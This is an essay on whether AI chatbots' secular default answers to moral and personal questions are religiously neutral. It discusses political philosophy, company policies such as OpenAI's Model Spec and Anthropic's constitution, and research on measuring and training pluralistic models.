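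Suppose three companies' chatbots all give the same purely therapeutic answer to "Should I forgive my father?" The first company's founder thinks religion is harmful and wants less of it. The second company doesn't know what its users believe and doesn't want to guess. The third has never thought about the matter, and its chatbot picked up the habit from its training examples. The effect on users is the same, but the first company's default is not neutral in intention or justification, while the second's is neutral in both. The third company has no bad intention, but it has no justification either.

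In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls considered neutrality of effect impracticable, because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to keep up than others. The same is true of chatbots, since even one that described every tradition fairly would weaken a group that keeps its members by not letting them hear about alternatives. If the critics require neutrality of effect, no default can satisfy them. Almost every company would meet the weaker requirement of neutral intention, since even the researchers who measured the omission of religion think it is probably unintentional.

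Neutrality of justification is a more useful standard. Alan Patten's *Equal Recognition* (2014) adds another, which compares how much a state helps each way of life rather than how well each one then does. By that standard, a neutral chatbot would give a Muslim who wants to act as a Muslim as much help as it gives a humanist who wants to act as a humanist.

### Can a chatbot avoid selecting?

A chatbot might avoid selecting anything by asking questions and leaving the decision to the user. Some sample answers in the October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) come close to this. In one example, a user has doubts about a boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when things started to change. In another, a user has cheated on a girlfriend and wonders whether she will ever forgive it. The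 approved reply calls forgiveness "deeply personal" and offers advice on rebuilding trust and communicating.

Both replies are kind and sensible, and OpenAI wrote them to illustrate rules that have nothing to do with religion. But they still reflect particular values. The first treats the user's own judgment as the authority, and the second offers the kind of help a couples counselor would. A priest might ask the second user about repentance before discussing communication, and a Confucian might ask the first what the two families expect. A chatbot's questions depend on what it treats as relevant, so even asking questions favors some considerations over others.

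But some selections are much narrower than others. "Is there a tradition you'd like me to draw on?" leaves nearly everything open, while "How did that make you feel?" points toward one kind of answer. The first premise is true, but it doesn't follow that all defaults are equally partial.

### Secular advice as common ground

The claim that omitting religion favors a rival view is easier to dispute. Believers and unbelievers can both use advice to sleep regularly, apologize or call a friend. A cookbook isn't atheist just because it doesn't mention saying grace. On this view, a secular default favors nobody because it contains only what everyone shares.

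Rawls's idea of public reason seems to support a secular default. He held that when citizens and officials decide basic questions of law and justice, they should offer reasons that people of other faiths, or of none, could reasonably accept. Because law coerces everyone, its justification should not depend on a scripture that only some people accept. By analogy, a chatbot that serves everyone should give reasons that everyone can accept.

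But Rawls was writing about state power. In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), he applied the requirement of public reason to judges, officials and candidates, and exempted the "background culture" of churches, universities and clubs, where people may argue from their whole outlook on life. Advice about a difficult father belongs to that background culture. A chatbot can't fine or jail a user who ignores its advice, so the main reason for the requirement doesn't apply.

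Rawls also denied that public reason is the same as secular reason. He treated secular philosophies of life much like religions, as outlooks that other citizens can reasonably reject. Neither "Forgive him because God forgave you" nor "Be true to yourself" is a public reason. The common-ground defense therefore applies to the advice about sleep but not to the assumption that the user's feelings come before the family's claims.

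In the FaithfulBench results described earlier, the default answers, given to users who didn't mention their faith, also suited Buddhist, Taoist and secular users better than Catholics and Sunni Muslims. This complicates the critics' conclusion too, because the split isn't between religious and secular users. The default may be defined less by secularism than by giving personal choice more weight than religious law, which would suit some religions better than others.

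The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a compromise in "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006). Citizens could use religious language in public debate, but courts, parliaments and officials would have to use language that everyone can understand and accept, so someone would have to translate the religious arguments. Habermas wanted secular citizens to help translate and to expect to learn something from it. One of his examples is the belief that God made human beings in his own image, which a secular person can restate as the belief that everyone has equal dignity.

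A chatbot could translate confession into secular terms by advising a guilty user to admit the wrong to another person and make amends. An atheist might find that helpful, but a Catholic who confesses expects absolution from someone with the authority to give it, and a plan for making amends doesn't supply that. In his speech "Faith and Knowledge" (2001), Habermas said that something was lost when sin became guilt. He required translation only inside state institutions. A law has to be written in one common language, but a chatbot can give a user the religious idea and its translation side by side.

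### The history of the secular

The common-ground defense assumes that secular advice is what remains after removing religion. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor calls such accounts "subtraction stories". In *A Secular Age* (2007), he argues that people had to construct modern unbelief over centuries, partly out of Christian reform movements. They developed new ideals, including that people can flourish without anything beyond this life and that each person should find their own way of living. If Taylor is right, an answer that tells the user to look inward for guidance draws on one of those ideals.

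In a related argument, the anthropologist Talal Asad claims in *Genealogies of Religion* (1993) and *Formations of the Secular* (2003) that the modern idea of religion as private belief, separate from law, politics and science, developed in Europe alongside the idea of the secular on which it depends. A chatbot relies on this idea of religion when it suggests exercise and therapy, then adds "if you are religious, you could also talk to clergy", treating religion as one optional resource for personal wellbeing. That may suit many Protestants, but it poorly describes the life of an observant Jew or Muslim, whose religious law also covers food, money and marriage.

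Neither Taylor's history nor Asad's proves that secular advice is wrong or that others can't use it. Modern medicine has a history too, and antibiotics work in every culture. Taylor supports secular states as long as they treat religious and nonreligious outlooks alike. But he and Asad undermine the assumption that a secular answer needs no defense while a religious one does.

### What users assume

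There is little direct evidence on whether users regard chatbots as impartial. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* says that ChatGPT works as a tool for learning only if people "trust ChatGPT to be objective". The company wants users to believe ChatGPT is objective, but many may not. A user who expects a Californian outlook from a Californian company can allow for it, as newspaper readers allow for a paper's politics.

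A bias is harder to allow for when people aren't warned of it. Visitors to a Catholic counseling service can usually tell from its name what to expect, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such name. People who watch for bias when they ask about abortion may also stop watching for it when they ask about insomnia after a funeral.

Even researchers looking for ideological bias can treat the default as neutral. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested a way to detect whether a company has changed a chatbot's hidden instructions to influence its users. In one pair of prompts, they labeled "You are a helpful assistant" as neutral, and the same sentence followed by a statement that the assistant is a Christian who believes the Bible as biased. They asked the same questions under both prompts, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and checked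 whether the average for each prompt differed from the other by more than it would if the answers were randomly shuffled between the two.

The method correctly classified 95 of 100 pairs of religious prompts for each of two GPT-4o models and 98 for Claude Sonnet 4. But it would give the same results with the labels reversed. If a company removed a Christian instruction from a Christian chatbot, the method would flag that change too. It detects that something has changed, but the two researchers decided which version to label neutral. Their choice was a convenient starting point for an experiment, but they can't represent the public.

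### What a company owes its users

Reaching many people doesn't normally create a duty to be impartial. Advice columnists and bestselling self-help writers have millions of readers, and few people think they wrong religious readers by leaving out prayer. A company is also free to build an openly Christian or humanist chatbot. If users can choose among chatbots with different outlooks, perhaps no single one has to be neutral.

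Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues defend a similar view in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026). Their study covered 19 models and 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists and writers. The researchers asked each model to describe each person in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. This method avoids the artificial questionnaires that make other studies of models' values hard to interpret.

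The answers varied with the language of the question and the developer's region. American models asked in English were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models asked in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favorable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty.

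Buyl and colleagues take these results as evidence for the philosophical claim that neutrality is culturally and ideologically defined. That goes further than the results allow, because disagreement among 19 models doesn't prove that no neutral position exists. The study does show that a developer can't point to its own model as the obvious neutral one. The title also goes beyond the evidence, because the team couldn't identify what caused the differences and didn't measure the views of the models' creators. The study covers only models from 2024 or earlier, and because it is about politics, it can't show how far models differ in their religious advice.

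The team advises governments to be wary of laws that require neutral models, since whoever defines "neutral" could use such a law to suppress opponents. They prefer rules that make developers disclose the choices behind a model's outlook and that prevent a few models from dominating. They borrow from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracy needs open competition between outlooks more than neutrality.

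Buyl and colleagues have a good case against laws that enforce neutrality, but competition does little for religious users if the competing models all leave religion out. Nearly all the models in the AllFaith tests did, so users don't yet have much choice on this point.

A company's duty to be neutral rests more firmly on its own promises than on how many users it has. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is meant to be objective by default, whereas an advice columnist never claims to be neutral. A company that makes such a promise should keep it however few users it has, though breaking it does more harm when there are more users.

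The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that a secular default wrongs religious users if the company presents it as impartial but could defend it only by assuming that religion doesn't matter. Many companies have a better defense, which is that they don't know what the user believes. That is a good reason not to tell a user to pray, but it doesn't justify treating the user's own feelings as the final authority, because the company doesn't know whether the user sees them that way either.

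### The same argument against a religious default

Suppose a company in a devout country releases a chatbot that suggests prayer and a visit to a pastor whenever anyone mentions guilt or grief. An atheist or a Sikh could use the four premises to complain that this favors Christianity. Anyone who accepts the argument against a secular default has to accept this complaint too.

A secular default does, however, exclude fewer people than a religious one would if it keeps to advice that people of any faith or none can use. Catholics and atheists can both use advice about sleep, but an atheist can't use advice to pray. This advantage shrinks when the secular answer also tells users whose wishes should come first.

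Believers can misjudge how inclusive their own language is. Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to turn their lives over to "God as we understood Him", a phrase meant to welcome people of any faith. Since the 1990s, several American appeals courts have ruled that the state can't force people to attend the program, because its content is religious. Those rulings are about coercion, which a chatbot doesn't use, but an atheist who feels excluded by AA's phrase is in much the same position as a traditional believer who hears "do what feels right for you" from someone who thinks those words suit everyone.

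### What OpenAI has promised

The Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI lists selective emphasis and the "omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways it could do so. Read literally, the rule covers only intentional steering, so a model that leaves out religion from habit doesn't break it.

Another rule goes further and bars the assistant from avoiding a topic merely because it is controversial, on the ground that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". That reasoning is close to the critics' second premise, and it concerns effect as well as intention. But the rule applies to refusals, and a chatbot that answers a question about grief without mentioning God hasn't refused to discuss anything.

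Under the spec, the assistant should also follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions, it should generally present laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a stance, although it should plainly condemn things like slavery and genocide. A purely therapeutic answer to "Should I forgive my father?" falls short of this rule if the question counts as a moral one. If it counts as a request for personal support, the sample answers about the boyfriend and the girlfriend are the better guide, and neither contains a cultural perspective.

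The instructions for dividing up an answer are also hard to apply to religion. They tell the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Billions of people accept that God answers prayers, but controlled trials have found little evidence for the belief. The spec doesn't explain how to combine the two measures when they conflict.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe further updates to the spec in December 2025 and August 2026, but neither summary mentions a change to the rules on objectivity. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can override objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so that it doesn't "quietly drift based on vibes". So a chatbot that notices a user's interest in Kaddish shouldn't start describing Jewish beliefs as facts, though it could presumably still suggest a rabbi. OpenAI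 concedes in the same post that deciding what counts as helpful and safe is "inherently value-laden", so it doesn't claim that its defaults are free of values. It says it wants to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" and leaves many choices to users and developers. It also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the spec.

### Anthropic's constitution and its religious advisers

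Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be a presence that people of many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them. This resembles neutrality of justification, because it depends on what people have reason to accept rather than how each tradition fares. Anthropic also compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. On questions that divide reasonable people because of differing values, such as abortion, Claude should normally give balanced information and not volunteer an opinion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so.

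The comparison with a judge works well for abortion but less well for ordinary advice, such as whether to forgive a parent, because people don't take those questions to a judge. Few people would call forgiving a parent a controversial subject, so Claude could follow the rule on contested issues perfectly and still answer every user who asks about it the way a therapist would.

According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Anthropic met with about 15 religious thinkers in late March 2026 to help refine its constitution. Greg Cootsona, who runs an organization called AI and Faith, remembers staff saying of the moral questions, "We can't answer them on our own." A meeting in late April extended beyond Christian thinkers and included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Latter-day Saint and Greek Orthodox participants. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part,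 believes the company is sincere. He also recalled uncertainty about "what do we do with this information now that we have it".

Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, suggested judging such companies by their actions and business incentives, whatever their intentions. That is a fair test for Anthropic, which chose its advisers, partly through personal recommendations, and doesn't have to act on their advice. Scientific American doesn't report any change to the constitution resulting from the meetings. Véliz also worries that religious language around AI can make people harder to reason with and more willing to obey their leaders. A company can learn from believers what its default leaves out, but consulting them can't make the default neutral, and humanists or Pagans could ask for meetings too.

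### Whose baseline?

The companies' critics also disagree about what makes a good answer. CEFE-AI, which describes itself as "not a proselytizing effort", took Americans' expectations as its baseline, while the evangelical Gospel Coalition uses a creed.

Seven Christian scholars graded seven AI systems' answers to seven common questions, including "Who is Jesus?" and "Does God exist?", for The Gospel Coalition's 2025 *AI Christian Benchmark*. A score of 65 or more means an answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of faith that most churches accept. A score of 80 or more means it also reflects the organization's founding documents and historic Protestant creeds, so a faithful Catholic answer might not reach 80.

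The report found that DeepSeek R1 and the search service Perplexity guided readers toward Christian faith, while Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and one of Meta's Llama models guided them away from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o took an "all sides" approach, giving roughly equal space to several traditions. The Gospel Coalition criticized Gemini's answers because most users would come to see Christianity as "one option among many". By the standard in OpenAI's Model Spec, Gemini's answers are much closer to a success, and leading users toward one faith would be a failure.

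Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, publishes two sets of scores that show how much a model's rating depends on the baseline. In Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), five models scored between 78 and 84 on general human flourishing in June, but between 61 and 70 on a Christian worldview. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for second on the first scale and came last on the second. The scales measure different things, so the gaps of 14 to 18 points don't measure anti-Christian bias.

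The Gospel Coalition wants a chatbot to answer a question about a tradition from the consensus of that tradition's members, then offer other perspectives. It doesn't ask companies to favor Christianity. This approach works for "What is the gospel?", which is plainly a question about Christianity, but not for "Does God exist?", which belongs to no single tradition. "Who is Jesus?" is nearly as difficult because Muslims honor him as a prophet. A company could treat that question as one about Christianity because most of the people who ask it in English are probably Christian. But it would then be choosing a tradition because it is common among the people asking, and the Coalition warns in the same report that language models mistake "the common for the true".

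## Kinds of pluralism and ways to build them

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternatives to a single default meant to suit everybody. In Overton pluralism, a chatbot sets out several views in one answer. In steerable pluralism, it answers from whichever tradition the user names. In distributional pluralism, it gives different answers to different people. Most later research uses these terms.

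### Three kinds and their measures

Overton pluralism means giving one answer that sets out the range of reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The usual measure is coverage:

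coverage = reasonable views the answer represents / all reasonable views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, use gun control as an example, on which they found six distinct views among Americans. An answer that represented only two of them would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. It would score 0.66 on a version of the measure that weights views by popularity, because 61% of participants held one of those two views and 5% held the other.

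Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from a particular tradition when asked. Someone has to judge that fidelity by the tradition's own standards. The FaithfulBench scores are one measure of it. An answer that changes when the user names a tradition may still be unfaithful, because a model can respond to the label with a stereotype, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.

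Distributional pluralism means giving different answers in the proportions in which a population holds them. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the model's shares and the population's. Suppose a population splits 50/30/20 over three answers and a model gives them 98%, 1% and 1% of the time. The distance is

½ × (0.48 + 0.29 + 0.19) = 0.48

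so 48% of the model's answers would have to change to match the population. Preference training with a weak drift penalty can produce a model like this.

A model can have a distance of zero from a population as a whole and still make large errors about the groups within it. In an example adapted from Wu and Bodhwani, half of a population is devout and half is secular, and 80% of the devout but only 20% of the secular think children should care for their parents at home. A model that swaps the two groups' figures correctly predicts a 50/50 split overall, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

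### A mother with dementia

Suppose a woman asks, "Should I move my mother into a care home?" Her mother has dementia and can no longer live alone.

An answer with full Overton coverage would explain that many people see care at home as a child's duty, while others think trained staff are kinder to someone with dementia. It would cover her mother's earlier wishes, the strain on the daughter's marriage and job, paid help at home, and what her siblings owe. She may already know most of this. She asked what to do, and a list of eight views doesn't help her decide. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, in which a fringe view gets the same space as a common one. They suggest stating how much support each view has, which would make the list more accurate but longer.

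If she asks for a Muslim answer, a steerable chatbot could start with the Quran's command to treat aging parents with kindness and humility, which leads many families to see care at home as a duty. It should add that many scholars accept professional care when the family can't meet a parent's needs. An answer claiming that good Muslims never use care homes would be a caricature, and so would a humanist answer based on the assumption that a humanist daughter will put her career first. Steering also doesn't help a woman who doesn't name a tradition.

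Distributional pluralism is a poor fit for personal advice. Suppose half of the population favors family care, 30% paid help at home and 20% a care home. A model that matched these shares would recommend a care home to one in five women seeking care for their mothers in identical situations, and a woman who asked twice could get different advice by chance. Sorensen and colleagues mainly propose distributional pluralism for other work, such as simulating a population or testing survey questions before people see them.

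A chatbot could instead tell her in one answer how opinion is divided. Models may be better at this than at sampling. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that models stated a group's split of opinion more accurately than they reproduced it over many separate answers. But knowing that half of her neighbors would keep their mothers at home doesn't tell her whether she should do the same.

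### How many views the models cover

Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured the coverage of eight older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Each participant answered three of the questions briefly, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented their own view. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 on average.

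The models covered 39% of the views on average, and the best, DeepSeek V3, covered 41%. An answer that represented only one view per question would have scored 17%. When a view counted as covered if any of the eight models included it, the combined score was 69%, so some views were missing from all of them. With views weighted by popularity, the models averaged 48%, below the 52% for an answer that satisfied only the largest group, so they often failed to represent the largest group's view too.

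However, the threshold may penalize balanced answers, because a rating of 4 means that participants feel "mostly represented". If an answer gave one paragraph to each of six views, every group might feel only partly represented, and the answer's coverage would be zero. The groups were also small. With three questions per person, each question had about 60 participants, so the ratings of about three people decided whether the model had covered a view held by 5%.

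For seven of the models, the team could compare coverage with perceived political slant, which an earlier study had measured. Models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41), but with only seven models, that could easily be chance. Still, coverage and neutrality can clearly differ, because a bland centrist answer may offend nobody and represent few people.

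Later benchmarks use other sources of opinion. *PerSpectra* combines debates from the website Kialo with Reddit discussions, and contains 3,810 arguments for 762 positions on 100 controversial topics. The tested models often counted too many viewpoints and misread concessions. For example, a model might treat "Home care is kinder, but I can't lift her" as an argument for home care. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' writing with individual people's responses without first sorting the responses into categories. This can reveal events or relationships that are missing from the models' writing and that a list of opinions would not include.

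Researchers have studied Overton pluralism less than the other two kinds. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works, 29 of which stated clearly enough both what the model should do and whose views it should reflect. Only four of the 29 concerned Overton pluralism, and all four looked at the population as a whole. None tested whether answers cover the range of views within one country or group, such as Indian Muslims.

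Post-training may help with coverage even though it makes a model's answers more alike. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that much of the variety is lost because post-trained models leave out irrelevant material and write longer answers, which combine points that the base model would have spread over several attempts. A user who asks once may therefore see more views than the base model would have given. Combining points doesn't help if the views were missing from the base model's answers.

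### Instructions, community models and rewards for coverage

The easiest way to get more views into an answer is to ask for them. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng and colleagues, 2024), an early, now dated experiment, tested the instruction "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives." The instruction didn't reliably improve coverage, and it often produced a stiff template of "on one hand" and "on the other". It also lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 54.6% to 48.5% when the model had to predict how people of a given religion would answer survey questions. The drop is unsurprising, since asking for diverse views conflicts with asking for one group's view.

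The team's own method added six small models to a large one. They trained each small model on text from a different community and had it comment on the user's question. The large model then used the comments in one of three ways:

- For Overton pluralism, it combined all the comments into one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it picked the comment that best fit the requested value or group and based its answer on that.
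- For distributional pluralism, it worked out the probability of each answer after reading each comment separately, then averaged the results, giving each community a weight such as its share of the population.

The method increased coverage of relevant values by 68.5% on average, and its answers were closer to survey results than those of the other methods. Developers can also add a small model for a neglected community without retraining the large one. But the six communities were readers and writers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing American news and social media. ChatGPT's accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points for political parties but by only 1.3 points for religions, so a set of communities chosen for politics evidently does little for religious groups such as Hindus or Pagans.

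A more recent approach trains one model to cover several views without being asked. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) had a model write several answers to each prompt and scored them automatically. An answer scored higher if it covered more of the views on a reference list and didn't repeat itself. For a small, three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score for covering the reference views was 16.6 with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 with a prompt explicitly asking for several views and 46.7 after training. The trained model also did better than a version of *Modular Pluralism* and a much larger OpenAI model.

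Fu and colleagues describe the reference lists as human perspectives, but a language model wrote the original lists and people then reviewed them. Another model added views where a list had fewer than five. High coverage therefore partly means including what another model would have included. The training also rewarded lines that began "In the perspective of", followed by a name and an explanation. This encourages the kind of list that would be little use to the woman with the care home question.

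### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Developers can also train a model on people's answers to the World Values Survey. Czolgowski and Iyasele did this with a Polish model, using the five American groups, all under 65, whose views it matched worst. They trained it on 1,180 answers to questions that weren't about religion, then asked it how important God is in the lives of people in those groups. The distance between the model's answers and the real ones fell by an average of 16.8% across the five groups, so the model had learned something about these Americans that carried over to religion.

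The same training made the model's answers much less like those of Chinese people, increasing the distance between them by an average of 50.2%. It brought the answers somewhat closer to those of Slovaks, whose religious views are more like Americans'. The model had apparently learned to rate God as more important whichever group it was representing. A smaller Chinese model got worse at representing even four of the five Chinese groups it was trained on. The training examples may have contributed to these problems because they contained only each group's most common answer, so a model couldn't learn from them that Americans disagree with one another.

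Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, studied what happens to disagreement in more detail. They trained six small open models on survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. One version of the training left out the United States and Australia. The models then answered 31 questions as if they were people of a given country, age, sex, education and so on. An alignment score measured how well each answer matched the real person's. A diversity score measured how much the answers differed between people from different countries.

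Training raised every model's alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but diversity fell sharply. The table shows the results of training on all 14 countries. The last two columns give the number of different options a model used for each question.

| | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options before | Options after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
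| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Real people | 37.9 | | 3.6 | |

When people were asked how often they attend religious services, they chose all seven options, and the most common one accounted for 39% of answers. The trained models mostly gave that answer. A chatbot trained this way would treat a Moroccan and a New Zealander almost alike, even though its alignment score had improved.

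The 50/30/20 population helps explain how both things can happen at once. A model that gives the three answers in the right proportions matches a randomly chosen person 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. The 98/1/1 model matches 49.5% of the time, and a model that always gives the most popular answer matches 50%. A score based on matching individuals therefore rewards a model for ignoring minorities. *Aligned but Flattened* uses a score of this type, with partial credit for near misses. Total variation distance ranks the same models in the opposite order. So the trade-off is real for the training methods and scores that researchers commonly use, but the results don't rule out a model that matches a population and keeps its variety.

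Matching the majority doesn't fully explain the models' answers, either. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of real people chose "trust somewhat", while nearly all the trained models always chose "do not trust very much". The researchers suggest that the models picked this option because it is close to most people's answers, but "trust somewhat" would have scored higher under the study's own rule.

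Zhang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and only on multiple-choice questions. Training that rewards a model for matching a whole distribution of answers might preserve more variety, but they did not test any remedy.

### Public input into written principles

Companies can consult the public on the principles they use in post-training. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. This method is called Collective Constitutional AI. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that the model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories and lost almost no general ability. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that nobody had directly tested whether the method makes answers more pluralistic.

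There is reason to doubt that it would, because the project kept principles that people across different opinion groups supported and dropped the divisive ones. One of the dropped principles put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A therapeutic answer about a difficult father differs from a Confucian one over much the same issue. Seeking consensus can produce good general rules, but it leaves a model without guidance on the questions that divide traditions.

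OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a similar exercise, in which the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company changed some of it in response to disagreements. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this kind of public feedback as a continuing investment. But even a representative sample of 1,000 people would include about three Sikhs and probably no Wiccans. People can also agree with a principle such as respecting different cultures and still disagree about what a chatbot should tell a woman whose mother has dementia. Showing them pairs of actual answers would reveal such disagreements better than asking about principles.

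### Settings that users choose

If users tell a chatbot what they want for themselves, it doesn't have to represent everyone. The humanist who complained on OpenAI's forum asked for a setting to do this, and Michael Graham of The Gospel Coalition recommends a standing instruction for Christians, so the idea appeals to people with opposite complaints. It also fits OpenAI's stated "emphasis on user and developer control", which Maginative quotes in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*.

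Some evidence supports such settings. In FaithfulBench, a single line about the user's faith made answers much more faithful. OpinionGPT, an earlier research system that Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, went further by letting users pick one of 11 add-ons for a single model, each trained on text reflecting a different geographic, political, gender or age bias. Its developers wanted to make biases visible instead of hiding them.

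A label such as "Catholic" is too vague to work well as a setting. A user might want Church teaching in answers about marriage and grief but no mention of religion in answers about tax, where it would be over-attribution. A useful setting would let her choose the subjects, the sources and how firmly the chatbot should keep to them when she objects. Most people never change default settings, though, so such a setting can't replace a good default. It also can't show that a chatbot is pluralistic, because, as Wu and Bodhwani stress, pleasing each user is different from representing the disagreements in a population.

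### Chatbots for one faith

Some religious communities have built their own chatbots. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* lists more than a dozen for Muslims, run by governments, companies or volunteers. Many search a collection of approved texts for relevant passages, then have a language model write an answer from them. These chatbots can cite the passages so that users can check them. Some are presented as educational, while others give answers that resemble a fatwa, a scholar's legal opinion. Several commercial services disclose little about their models or sources.

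Raza Merchant's hyder.ai is for Shia Muslims. Shia Toolkit, an app that includes it, describes it as "exclusively trained" on Shia teachings and says it has over 400,000 data points from Twelver sources. "Exclusively" is probably loose wording, because a model usually needs far more text than one tradition's writings to learn to write fluently. Merchant told Brown that when scholars disagree, hyder.ai is meant to identify whose position it is giving and avoid presenting one opinion as binding on everyone. If this works, it would prevent one of the most common errors about Islamic law. Neither source includes a test of hyder.ai's accuracy.

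Even a Shia chatbot doesn't suit all Shia Muslims. Ismaili Gnosis, a site about the Ismaili branch, has a chatbot that answers only from the site's own material. Twelvers believe that the twelfth imam has been hidden since the ninth century, while most Ismailis follow a living imam, the Aga Khan. A Twelver chatbot and an Ismaili one should therefore answer "Who is the imam today?" differently, and a general-purpose chatbot asked for "the Shia answer" should give both answers.

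Specialized chatbots have the advantage of a declared outlook, so a user who opens hyder.ai knows what kind of answer to expect. They are less useful to someone who doesn't know that a question has a religious side, or whose tradition is too small or poor to build one. Helland also pointed out to Brown that whoever trains such a chatbot affects how users understand the faith. A government that runs one can favor the scholars it approves of.

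### Who decides which views are reasonable

Overton pluralism requires someone to list the reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues' two tests, evidence and popularity, can give results that few people would accept. The popularity test admits prejudices wherever they are common, such as distrust of atheists. It also excludes the views of small groups. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, a position that hardly anyone else shares. Omitting that position would make an answer useless to a Witness facing surgery, but would be sensible when answering most other patients.

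Survey methods don't remove the need to judge which views should count and how much. A benchmark that surveys 60 Americans per question will rarely record a Sikh view, so a model's score won't suffer if it leaves that view out. Weighting views by popularity makes small traditions count for even less, while weighting all views equally lets an opinion held by three people count as much as the majority's. Researchers can justify either choice, but only on moral grounds.

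The same difficulty arises with some facts. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 factual claims listed as disputed in the Wikidata database. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and having the models reason first did more harm than good. Theravada Buddhists, for example, traditionally date the Buddha's death to about 544 BCE, while many historians put it more than a century later, so a chatbot that gives one date should say whose it is. But a database can also list a dispute that the evidence has settled, so acknowledging every dispute would repeat the mistake of treating the age of the universe as a matter of opinion.

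A company can't avoid excluding some views from its chatbot's answers, but it can publish its rule for doing so. For instance, it could exclude claims that the evidence contradicts, and consult people from the relevant traditions on moral questions. Outsiders could then object to a particular exclusion, which they can't do when the rule exists only in a reward model.

### Dissenters within a tradition

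Steering a model toward a tradition raises the question of whose version it should follow. The Catholic Church forbids contraception, but most American Catholics don't consider it wrong. A model trained on surveys of American Catholics would learn the majority's view, while a chatbot that searches the Catechism would give the official one. Either would misrepresent some Catholics if it called its answer "the Catholic view".

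Labels also predict less about people than designers may assume. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study in which details such as age, sex and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on most subjective tasks. Training can also worsen alignment for people who differ from the majority. Zhang and colleagues describe one Nigerian profile for which a Qwen model's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training, although the model's average over all profiles rose.

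More specific labels help only up to a point. A chatbot could be built for Ismailis, but they also disagree with one another, and smaller groups leave researchers with fewer people to learn from. A better remedy is to attribute each position to its source. For example, "The Catechism forbids it, though many Catholics disagree" is accurate whether the reader is a bishop or a dissenter. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* points out that Islamic jurists have long expected principled disagreement and named the school behind a ruling.

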